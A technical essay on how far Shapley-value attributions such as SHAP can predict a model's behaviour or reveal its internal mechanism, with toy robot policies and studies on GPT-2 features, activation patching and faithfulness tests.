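Bilodeau and colleagues apply their theorem to SHAP and to Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. For SHAP, they prove the result for the marginal version and leave the conditional version to future work. Using a fixed baseline does not avoid the problem, since both policies in the example have a share of 0.25 when the baseline is a distance of 0.

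Conditional values can violate the linearity property when inputs are correlated. In the earlier case where one sensor copies another and the policy reads only the original, a linear method would have to give the copy zero, but the conditional method gives it 0.25. The theorem therefore doesn't cover conditional values, but they are no better at predicting the policy's responses. With a single input, conditional and marginal values are identical, so the rising and falling policies also have the same conditional share.

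Using a more relevant baseline does not solve the problem either. Albini and colleagues describe work that uses counterfactuals, inputs for which the model makes a different decision, as the baseline for SHAP. The shares then add up to the difference between the actual decision and an alternative that someone cares about. But each input's share averages several marginal contributions, and as Kumar and colleagues point out, the effect of changing only that input to its value in the alternative is just one of them. Suppose a robot stops only if both of its sensors are on, and both are currently off. If the baseline has both on, each sensor gets half the credit for the robot not stopping, even though turning on either one alone would not make it stop.

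### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorem guarantees that confusing pairs of models exist, and one pair is enough to lower the worst-case rates. But a trained policy may be very different from both models, so an engineer might accept the theorem and still expect the sign of a share to be right most of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of polynomials, the sign of a Shapley value is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. Their proof gives a lower limit of about 29%, but it relies on the unstated assumption that the baseline readings average zero.

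A similar calculation shows how much the error rate can depend on the reading. Take *f*(*x*) = *ax*² + *bx*, with *a* and *b* drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and let the baseline readings have the same distribution. The share and the slope are

$$\phi=a(x^2-1)+bx,\qquad f'(x)=2ax+b.$$

Suppose the engineer assumes that a positive share for an above-average reading means that raising the reading would raise the output, and that a negative share means that raising it would lower the output. This assumption is wrong for 11% of these functions at *x* = 2, 35% at *x* = 1 and 56% at *x* = 0.5, where guessing at random would be more accurate. The error rate is lower far from the average because the squared term usually dominates both the share and the slope there, so they tend to have the same sign.

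Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten retrained networks per dataset and 20 test examples. They tested attributions on two tasks. In recourse, a person wants to know which way to change an input to get a better result. In the search for spurious features, a developer wants to know whether the output responds to an input that should not matter. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often performed close to random guessing on these tasks. The comparison included three methods that the theorem does not cover: plain gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at slightly altered copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs around the input.

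These experiments matter because nobody designed the networks to defeat the attributions, and retraining makes it less likely that the result came from one unusual network. But the experiments used only 20 examples per dataset, and the networks made predictions on standard datasets instead of acting as policies. We cannot estimate from these results how often a share would have the wrong sign for a robot's controller.

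### Knowing more about the model

The theorem assumes that the engineer knows little about the model in advance. Günther and colleagues examine how much background knowledge it takes for an explanation to add anything. They represent this knowledge as a class of functions that might include the model. Learning the model's prediction for one input rules out the functions that disagree with it, and learning the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, for some samples of other inputs, it rules out at least one combination of outputs that was possible before.

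Marginal SHAP values are provably never informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. This result holds for every tree in the class and almost every input, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues needed only one confusing pair. The marginal values depend on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with the input being explained. A deep tree can put each point of a sample in its own tiny region that contains no point sharing a coordinate with the input. It can then produce any output at the sampled points without changing the SHAP values.

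The same is true of additive models built from deep trees, even though their shares match the separate functions exactly, apart from a constant. So interactions do not cause the problem. More explanations do not solve it either, since Günther and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of explanations.

Limiting the depth of the trees makes the Shapley values informative. A tree with at most *K* successive splits has at most $2^K$ different outputs. A large enough sample can include all of these outputs, leaving none that could be varied to adjust the tree's Shapley values.

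Günther and colleagues stress that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that being informative is not sufficient. Two shallow trees for the robot with distances from 0 to 10 illustrate this. Each needs only two splits: the first brakes between 4.9 and 6.9, and the second between 3.1 and 5.1. At a distance of 5, both trees brake and both have a share of 0.8. If the distance increases to 6, only the first still brakes. The engineer could therefore know the share and that the tree has only two splits, and still be unable to predict its response.

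An engineer can still learn something from a value that is "uninformative" in this technical sense. Suppose a policy with one input brakes with probability 0.95, and the input's share is 0.9, so the average braking probability over the baseline readings is 0.05. Since a probability cannot be negative, at most a tenth of baseline readings can give a braking probability of 0.5 or more. The chance that ten random baseline readings all do so is at most one in ten billion. The definition ignores this kind of evidence because it allows the tree to be chosen after the sample, and some deep tree will fit any ten readings, but a real policy is fixed before anyone samples its inputs. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability, rather than with certainty, to future research.

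Correlated inputs can make marginal SHAP values less informative, even for simple functions. Günther and colleagues consider functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. The values are informative for these functions if every combination of inputs can occur. If two inputs are always equal and the functions average zero, the values are completely uninformative because they depend on outputs for combinations that never occur, as with the copied sensors.

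Gradients measure the slope directly, so they can tell the rising policy from the falling one. But Günther and colleagues prove that they too are uninformative if the slope can change arbitrarily fast, since the function may turn around immediately after the point where we measured it. They become informative if we know limits on both the slope and how quickly it changes. For example, if the slope at *x* is a positive number *g* and it changes by at most β per unit of input, then for an increase of *h*

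$$f(x+h)-f(x)\ge gh-\tfrac{\beta}{2}h^2.$$

The output is therefore certain to rise for any increase in the input smaller than 2*g*/β. With *g* = 0.1 and β = 0.2, this covers any increase below 1. Engineers rarely have a useful value of β for a trained network, and without one they can't draw a firm conclusion from the gradient about a change of any particular size.

Günther and colleagues still consider these explanations reasonable heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. They are concerned about safety-critical and legal uses, where people expect an explanation to be reliable. There, they want the explanation to include information about how complex the model is.

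### Height and slope

Enouen and Liu defend SHAP by arguing that a share measures how far a feature raises or lowers the output relative to a reference, so tests that treat it as a slope are "ill-posed". This is correct, as shown by the table for Kumar and colleagues' quadratic, where the Shapley value is highest exactly where the slope is zero. But people who use a share to decide how to change an input are reading it as a slope, which by the same argument is a mistake.

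Their own theorem shows that SHAP values are enough to answer every question about a class of models if and only if the models have no feature interactions. But Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models built from deep trees, even though these models have no interactions when their inputs are independent.

The two results fit together because they assume different amounts of information. Enouen and Liu's proof uses the shares at the original input and at every input that differs from it in one feature. For the braking robot, this means a whole curve of shares:

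| Distance | Share in rising policy | Share in falling policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The curve immediately distinguishes the policies. In an additive model with independent inputs, each curve has the same shape as the corresponding part of the model. Günther and colleagues allow only a finite number of explanations, which leaves gaps where a deep tree's output can be anything.

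When features interact, even the full curve can have the wrong slope. In the earlier product model, whose two features average zero, the first feature's share is *x*₁*x*₂/2. As *x*₁ changes, this share changes only half as fast as the output. The other half of the change appears in the second feature's share, even though the second feature stays fixed.

Efficiency does give an exact statement about changes, provided we include every feature's share. If an input changes from *x* to *x*′ and the baseline stays the same, then

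$$f(x')-f(x)=\sum_i\bigl(\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)\bigr).$$

For the original two-sensor robot, turning *b* off changes the shares from 0.55 and 0.25 to 0.5 and 0. The changes of −0.05 and −0.25 add up to −0.3, the change in the probability of stopping. But to calculate the new shares, we have to run the policy with *b* off, which already gives us the new probability of stopping.

Enouen and Liu suggest checking whether to trust SHAP for a given task by training an additive model and comparing it with the original. If the additive model is just as accurate or can easily reproduce the original's predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. Additive models often do well on tabular data, but in Enouen and Liu's experiment on classifying birds in photographs, the gap between the two models was large.

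This check detects only interactions in the model. The quadratic passes perfectly because every function of one input is additive, yet its Shapley value of +2 does not show that raising *x* would lower the score. Correlated inputs cause another problem. Enouen and Liu use the conditional version of SHAP, in which information shared between inputs counts as an interaction. Their results show that an additive model can then match the original exactly even though the condition in their theorem does not hold. A failed check is a good reason for caution, but an engineer still cannot predict the effect of a change from a single set of shares when the check passes.

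### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. They report that repeated evaluations like these can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. We can find out whether the robot would brake more readily at a distance of 6 than at 5 by evaluating its policy at both distances. At 5, both the rising and falling policies give 0.6. At 6, the rising policy gives 0.7 and the falling policy gives 0.5. Computing exact Shapley values would usually take many more evaluations and would not answer the question.

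A question about a whole range of inputs takes more evaluations. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether any distance between 4 and 6 makes the robot fail to brake. If it fails at 5% of those distances, the chance that *n* random trials all miss the failures is

$$(1-0.05)^n,$$

which drops below 5% after 59 trials. A failure confined to a much narrower range could easily escape 59 trials, and no finite number of trials can rule out an arbitrarily narrow one. To do that, the engineer would need a limit on how fast the policy's output can change, just as with gradients. The difference is that each evaluation is at least a correct answer for the input that the engineer tried.

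Testing every combination of ten settings for each of eight inputs would take 100 million evaluations. The engineer needs far fewer if she only wants to know how often a random change to the eight inputs stops the robot from braking. As before, if the failure rate is 5% or more, the 59 trials will very probably reveal at least one failure.

The engineer still has to decide whether to change only one of the network's inputs or also the others that would have changed with it in the world. For example, if the robot would have driven faster at a greater distance, the second option means changing the speed reading too.

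## Do the values describe the network's internal computation?

Running a policy on altered inputs shows what it does, but not how the network computes its output. An engineer who wants to repair a network, or predict what happens if part of it fails, needs to know which internal steps produce the action. Exact Shapley values for the inputs cannot show this because, as we saw with the first robot, networks that work differently can have the same values.

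### Two circuits for one policy

Suppose a robot stops if either of its sensors is on and drives otherwise. We write 1 for "on" and "stop", and 0 for "off" and "drive". Two small networks can compute this policy, both using ReLU(*z*), which equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise.

The priority network has one unit that copies *a* and another that responds only when *b* is on and *a* is off:

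$$u=a,\qquad w=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad \text{stop}=u+w.$$

The clear-path network has a single unit that responds only when both sensors are off:

$$n=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b),\qquad \text{stop}=1-n.$$

The two networks give the same output in all four states, so their Shapley values are the same. When both sensors are on and the baseline has both off, each sensor gets 1/2. But if a fault set every hidden unit to zero, the robot with the priority network would never stop, while the robot with the clear-path network would never move.

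*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls the property behind this "implementation invariance". A method has this property if it gives the same attributions to any two networks whose outputs match on every input. Shapley values have it because they are calculated only from the network's outputs. Input attributions therefore cannot identify a mechanism, however many are computed. In the braking example, a curve of shares was enough to distinguish the rising policy from the falling one, but even the shares for every state and every baseline could not distinguish the priority network from the clear-path network.

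Invariance is still desirable when the question is about behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training from different starting points can produce different weights for the same function, and they consider it undesirable for attributions to change as a result. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that attributions without this property may reflect unimportant details of a network's structure instead of its decisions. If a company compresses a policy without changing any of its outputs, an auditor studying those outputs should not get a different explanation.

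Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two equivalent networks:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),$$

$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, with a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through the layers, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for *f* but 2 and −1 for *g*. Both pairs add up to the output of 1, so you can't tell from the sum that they differ.

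*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance. This holds for exact Shapley values, but Deep SHAP, the SHAP package's fast estimator for neural networks, builds on DeepLIFT, so its estimates can depend on the implementation. Invariance also applies only to the output we attribute to the inputs, so two networks with the same action probabilities can still have different attributions for their logits.

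### Making the network's parts the players

Researchers can study the mechanism by treating internal parts of the network as the players, as in the early work on evolved agents. These parts can be neurons or attention heads, which move information between words in a language model. A coalition is then a set of parts that work normally. Researchers remove the other parts by replacing their activations (outputs) with zero, an average, or values recorded on another input.

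The axioms hold as before, but so does the difficulty of deciding what "absent" means. With both sensors on, the hidden units of the two networks have these Shapley values:

| Unit | Absent units set to zero | Absent units set to their value with both sensors off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority network, copy of *a* | 1 | 1 |
| Priority network, "*b* but not *a*" | 0 | 0 |
| Clear-path network, "both off" | 0 | 1 |

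These shares reveal something that the input shares missed: the priority network stops because of the unit that copies *a*. But the clear-path unit gets all of the credit or none, depending on the replacement. Its activation is already zero when both sensors are on, so setting it to zero changes nothing.

The attributions within one layer can also add up to the full difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) shows that this holds in any hidden layer for conductance, which extends Integrated Gradients to neurons. The Shapley values of a layer's units have the same sum if every path through the network crosses the layer and absent units take their activations from the baseline input, because replacing the whole layer then produces the baseline output. A network with ten such layers has ten ways to divide the same total, and none of them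 shows how one layer contributes to the next. A layer's attention heads alone usually don't meet the first condition, because information can bypass them.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) argue in *Neuron Shapley* that treating layers separately ignores interactions between them. They treated all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, as players in a single game and divided the network's accuracy among them. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average. Disabling the ten filters with the largest shares cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and disabling the top 20 cut it to 8%. Disabling 20 random filters made no difference.

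Ghorbani and Zou also used the shares to repair a network that identified gender from photographs. Disabling the filters with the most negative shares raised its accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. These results are stronger evidence than a plausible-looking explanation, because they changed the network and measured what happened. But the results support the ranking of the filters more than the exact shares. To save computation, Ghorbani and Zou treated a filter's contribution as zero whenever so many others were missing that the network had stopped working.

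Putting the units from all layers in a single game can make an essential unit look minor. Suppose a signal passes through ten units in a row, each copying the one before. Disabling any of them blocks the signal, but symmetry and efficiency give each unit only one tenth of the credit. If we treated each unit as a separate layer with its own game, each would get all the credit in its game.

The game can also be limited to a single attention head. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats the head's query, key and value as the players. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Each player carries activations from either an original prompt or a contrasting one, so exact Shapley attributions require only eight coalitions. These attributions add up to the change in the head's total importance.

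Shapley values can divide a quantity other than the model's output. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each word, cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. Attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the maximum flow through them, does give Shapley values within a layer. But these values divide the flow of attention, and a large flow may have little effect on the output.

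### Effects that need not add up

Causal mediation analysis measures the effects of particular interventions instead of dividing a total. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used it to study gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 2.4% and 31.5%.

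To measure a neuron's indirect effect, which is how much of such a change passes through it, they keep "nurse" in the sentence but give the neuron the activation it would have had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they change the word to "man" but hold the neuron at its original activation.

To relate these effects to Shapley values, we can treat the neuron, *M*, and all the other paths through the network, *D*, as two players. Apart from a scaling factor, the indirect effect is what *M* adds when it joins first, whereas *M*'s Shapley value also counts what it adds when it joins second. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only if *M* and *D* do not interact. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects nearly added up to the total for the attention heads, but this need not hold in a nonlinear network.

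Neurons behaved very differently. In GPT-2 Small, the indirect effects of individual neurons added up to 4.0, but replacing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap could come from measuring effects as proportional changes in a ratio. If many small increases that sum to 4 compounded, their combined effect would be about $e^4-1$, or 54. However, Vig and colleagues report similar findings with other measures.

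Shapley values for the same neurons would add up to 112.3. Most of that total would come from coalitions in which many neurons change together, so an engineer could not use a neuron's share to predict the effect of changing it alone. The effects measured by changing one neuron at a time give that information directly, and they don't add up to the total, which is a sign that the neurons interact.

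Activation patching is a closely related technique. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes how to find where a model represents a landmark. We run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with some of the saved activations copied in. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", those activations carry information about the landmark. The choice of prompts matters because this pair cannot reveal parts of the network that treat both landmarks alike.

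Patching a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the model's behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the normal one is necessary to maintain it. If two parts work like an AND gate, restoring either one alone does nothing, but corrupting either one changes the behaviour. If they work like an OR gate, restoring either one changes the behaviour, but corrupting either one alone does nothing. A Shapley value averages the two results, so it gives each part half the credit for both gates, as it did with the AND and OR robots.

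This averaging has an advantage when a network contains backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that become active only when another head is disabled, and cite a finding that the backup restores about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose a head contributes 1 to the output, and its backup would contribute 0.7 if the head were missing:

| Part | Effect of disabling it alone | Shapley value |
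|---|---|---|
| Main head | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Backup head | 0 | 0.35 |

Disabling only the main head greatly understates its importance. Its Shapley value is larger because the calculation also includes the case where the backup is missing. But the backup then gets about a third of the credit for the output, even though it contributed nothing in the normal run. An engineer would learn more from the four separate outputs than from either column.

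Patching one part at a time also doesn't show whether that part's effect would be the same after a change elsewhere in the network. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that it can miss interactions that patching two parts together would reveal. They ran 185 experiments on GPT-2 Small and two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of them, the interaction they expected from the connection between the two parts was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when they patched both together.

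Kadu and colleagues then tested a known circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". One head in the circuit copies the name "Mary", and an earlier head helps direct it away from "John". They measured the effect of replacing the later head's output, with the earlier head unchanged and with it altered. In the median run, altering the earlier head changed that effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. The effects of the two heads were therefore nearly additive, at least when the researchers fixed the later head's output directly.

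### Shapley values for a language model's features

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also use a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP values for these features predict the effects of changing them.

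Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for its seventh layer. They trained two probes, which are small classifiers, to tell positive film-review sentences from negative ones using the features' activations at the last token. One probe was linear and had 76% accuracy. The other was a neural network with 32 hidden units and had 74% accuracy. They used SHAP to divide each probe's output among the features, then averaged each feature's signed shares over 2,000 sentences not used to train the probes.

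They then intervened on GPT-2 itself, either setting a feature to zero (ablation) or increasing it (steering). They converted the altered features back into activations, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much its logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful" changed. For comparison, they passed the activations through the autoencoder without altering any feature, so that its reconstruction errors would not count as effects.

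The main test steered each of 116 features at the last token. It measured importance as the rank correlation between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the effects, and direction as the same correlation with the signs included.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe's weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
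| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP's correlations with importance were modest but statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Its correlations with direction were not significant. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the steering test on ten random sets of 20 features, none of the 150 tests was significant after correction across all the sets, although tests on samples this small could easily miss a real correlation.

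For the neural probe, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, well above their correlations with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement among attribution methods is not evidence that they are causally faithful. (For the linear probe, the three methods are algebraically identical, so their perfect agreement there means nothing.)

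The poor results for direction have a simpler explanation in the linear case, where positive and negative shares largely cancel when averaged over many sentences. The average share is the probe's weight times the difference between the feature's average over the 2,000 test sentences and its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is only sampling error, and its sign is nearly random. The averaged values would therefore have failed to predict direction even if the probe had matched GPT-2 perfectly. The weights do not contain this random factor, and they had the highest correlation with direction in the table.

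Shares for individual sentences avoid this cancellation. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested them by ablating features in 100 sentences. Among each sentence's active features, its own shares correlated with direction at an average of 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural probe. The averaged shares did worse, at −0.311 and −0.438. Individual shares therefore predicted direction, but only weakly.

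Natural sentences don't come with a correct answer, so Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known effect on sentiment. For insertions, they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. For deletions, they removed a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the features whose activations had changed above randomly chosen ones. Their measure, AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing:

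| Edit | AUROC | Correlation with ablation effects |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Deletion | 0.520 | 0.254 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that attribution is better at detecting that a feature has influence than that it has none. The position of the edit could also matter, because they inserted words at the end of the sentence, next to the token the probe reads, whereas a deleted word could come from anywhere in it.

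SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output, and this mismatch is the main limit on what we can infer from the study. A probe can learn to use information that GPT-2 contains but does not use when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful", so even exact Shapley values for the probe could describe GPT-2 poorly. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to test whether the features affected GPT-2's output, but this means we cannot attribute the weak correlations to Shapley's rule alone.

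Other evidence suggests that the mismatch matters. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared two ways to predict the effect of ablating a feature in four language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Predictions from a linear probe had the right sign in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model, while predictions from the gradient of the model's own output did in 91% to 97%. Part of the difference arose because the paper counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probes often predicted no change for features that were active only at tokens the probes did not read.

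A more direct test of Shapley values would use GPT-2's own logit difference as the characteristic function and the autoencoder's features as the players. That test would still cover only one layer of a small language model judging film reviews. A robot's policy has different inputs, and its actions affect what it observes next, so its features would need a separate test.

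## How can a claim drawn from Shapley values be tested on a policy?

To test a claim drawn from the two-sensor robot's shares of 0.55 and 0.25, such as "the robot relies mainly on sensor *a*", we have to work out what the claim implies about the policy's output in some other state and then run the policy there. The result can refute the claim, but no experiment on the robot can refute the shares themselves, because they follow by arithmetic from four probabilities.

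Inspecting the shares is no substitute for testing the claim. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses SHAP on a policy that controls industrial compressed-air systems. It averages the shares to find consistently important inputs, plots them against the readings to judge whether the policy's responses are physically plausible, and examines single decisions to validate unusual cases. Such plots can alert an engineer to a fault, but a plausible plot shows only that the shares match what the engineer expected.

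### The tunnel in Breakout

Researchers had the same problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three of those had further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

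Atrey and colleagues recommend that such claims state which objects are salient, what representation this implies the agent has learned, and what behaviour results from it. They applied this pattern to a well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. Saliency maps often highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them.

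If the tunnel explains the highlight, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this in a version of the game whose state they could edit. They mirrored the wall, mirrored the wall together with the ball and paddle, and shifted the bricks sideways. The highlight did not follow the tunnel, so neither the tunnel itself nor its position relative to the ball and paddle could explain the original pattern.

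This comparison was between heatmaps, so it refutes the usual reading of the maps more directly than it refutes the belief about the agent. The agent might still aim at tunnels, but only on the side where it usually digs them. Although the maps did not show Shapley values, a claim such as "the agent braked because of the obstacle, as the sensor's large share shows" has the same structure and needs the same kind of test.

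The choice of edit matters too. Atrey and colleagues distinguish edits that change only the pixels, edits that change the game's state but preserve the concept of interest, and "fat-hand" edits, which unintentionally change something else relevant. Setting the robot's input for *a* to "off" while the obstacle stays in place changes only the input. Moving the obstacle changes the world, and is a fat-hand edit if it also switches *b* off.

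### What the common tests can refute

The deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add inputs in order of their shares, also work on a policy. Deleting *a* first takes the robot's probability of stopping from 0.9 to 0.3 and then 0.1, while deleting *b* first takes it from 0.9 to 0.6 and then 0.1. The faster fall supports ranking *a* above *b*. But both tests use only the order of the features, so a poor curve can refute a ranking, but a good one can't confirm the sizes of the shares. Shares of 0.8 and 0 would give the same curves as the Shapley values.

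A steep fall may also come from feeding the policy unfamiliar inputs. ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids this by training a new model without the top-ranked features and measuring how much accuracy it loses. But the new model may rely on different features from the original policy. Suppose sensor *b* always copies *a* and the policy reads only *a*. If we remove *a* and retrain, the new policy can use *b* and lose nothing, although the original policy depended entirely on *a*.

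To test an explanation in reinforcement learning, researchers often measure the agent's performance instead of its action. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the usual test, in which researchers remove the features, states or training data that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent performs much worse. Removing the uncritical ones should make little difference. This test suits an explanation of the return, but it can wrongly reject an explanation of the action. At the junction with two equally short routes, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns, yet hiding it does not reduce the return.

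To test the sizes of the shares, we can compare the change they predict with the change that occurs. *Infidelity*, a measure described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, averages the squared difference over many edits. For on–off sensors, let *R* be the set that we switch off. The measure then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in R}\phi_i-\bigl(v(F)-v(F\setminus R)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

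The next table applies it to the original robot and to the three robots with shares of 0.4 and 0.4. Each cell in the middle columns gives the predicted drop in the probability of stopping, followed by the actual drop.

| Robot | *a* off | *b* off | Both off | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55, 0.6 | 0.25, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.002 |
| AND | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.107 |
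| OR | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.107 |
| Additive | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 |

The AND and OR robots get the same poor score for opposite reasons, so an engineer should look at the separate errors as well as their average. Efficiency guarantees a match when both sensors go off, but not the best score. For the original robot, shares of 0.567 and 0.267 would reduce the infidelity from 0.0017 to 0.0011, even though they add up to 0.833 instead of 0.8.

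Changing a single input can also hide the policy's dependence on it. In the OR robot, switching *a* off changes nothing because *b* is still on. This refutes the claim that the robot needed *a*, but not the claim that its policy responds to *a*, which can be tested by switching *b* off first and then *a*.

The randomisation test is a more basic check, which replaces the network's weights with random ones. If the attributions stay the same, they cannot be describing what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* collects published results of this kind for many methods but lists none for Kernel SHAP or for TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for decision trees. Passing would be weak evidence anyway, because Shapley values depend on the network's outputs and will usually change when the outputs do.

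The survey also cites research by Tomsett and colleagues where the method that scored best on one faithfulness measure often scored worst on another. We should expect some disagreement, since a ranking, a predicted change and a contribution to the return are different claims.

### Tests that the method passes by definition

Some researchers score an explanation by whether its attributions add up to the difference in output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this check trivial for methods that satisfy efficiency as an axiom. The check would therefore favor Shapley values over gradients without providing any evidence about the policy.

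A less obvious kind of circularity arises when the test removes features in the same way as the attribution method. In *FairFRESH*, Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini (2026) built a system that recommends food to households and divided the usefulness of its recommendations among five components, such as taste and what is in the pantry. They then removed each component and measured the loss. The losses correlated at 0.763 with the Shapley values and at 0.597 with the Banzhaf index, which averages marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition. Sathvik and colleagues acknowledge that the test used the same removal operator as the attributions, so it does not establish causal faithfulness in a stronger sense.

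The formula for the Shapley value shows how closely the two sides of this comparison are related. The loss from removing component *i* is

$$v(F)-v(F\setminus\{i\}),$$

which is one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value of *i* averages. With five components, it has a weight of 1/5 in the Shapley value but only 1/16 in the Banzhaf index. Part of the measured loss is therefore already in the attribution.

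We can estimate how much correlation this produces by itself. Suppose all 32 coalition values were independent random numbers with the same variance. Over many such games, the correlation between an attribution and the corresponding loss would be

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{\sum_S w_S^2}},$$

where $w_S$ is the weight of each marginal contribution and *w* is the weight of the one that the test measures. This gives 0.61 for the Shapley value and 0.25 for the Banzhaf index. The coalition values in a real system are not independent random numbers, so we cannot simply subtract these figures from the reported ones. But a correlation of 0.763 is less impressive when meaningless values would produce 0.61, and the Shapley value's lead over the Banzhaf index may come from its larger weight on the measured term.

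A better test would remove components in a different way from the Shapley calculation. Sathvik and colleagues tried two ways of removing the pantry information, although not to test the attributions. With the real information, the system's top 20 recommendations included 29.3% of the foods that a person ate the next day. Setting the pantry input to zero reduced this to 8.3%, and replacing it with a random set of foods reduced it to 4.5%. Attributions calculated by setting inputs to zero would be more persuasive if they also predicted the effects of random replacement. The audit of typed decision models has a similar overlap, because both its Shapley calculation and its deletion test delete words.

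### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness in two parts. *Agreement* requires an attribution to predict the effects of a specified family of interventions to within a chosen tolerance. If Δ is the actual change in the output, $\hat\Delta$ the change that the attribution predicts and ξ the tolerance, then

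$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi.$$

*Validity* requires the interventions to produce states like those the model trained on, or states where its training explicitly regularised its behaviour.

The original robot's shares satisfy agreement with a tolerance of 0.05 if the interventions are switching sensors off. The AND and OR robots would need a tolerance of 0.4, which is too large to be useful. If the only intervention is switching both sensors off, every robot's shares pass with a tolerance of zero because of efficiency. A claim that an explanation is "faithful" is therefore incomplete without the interventions and the tolerance.

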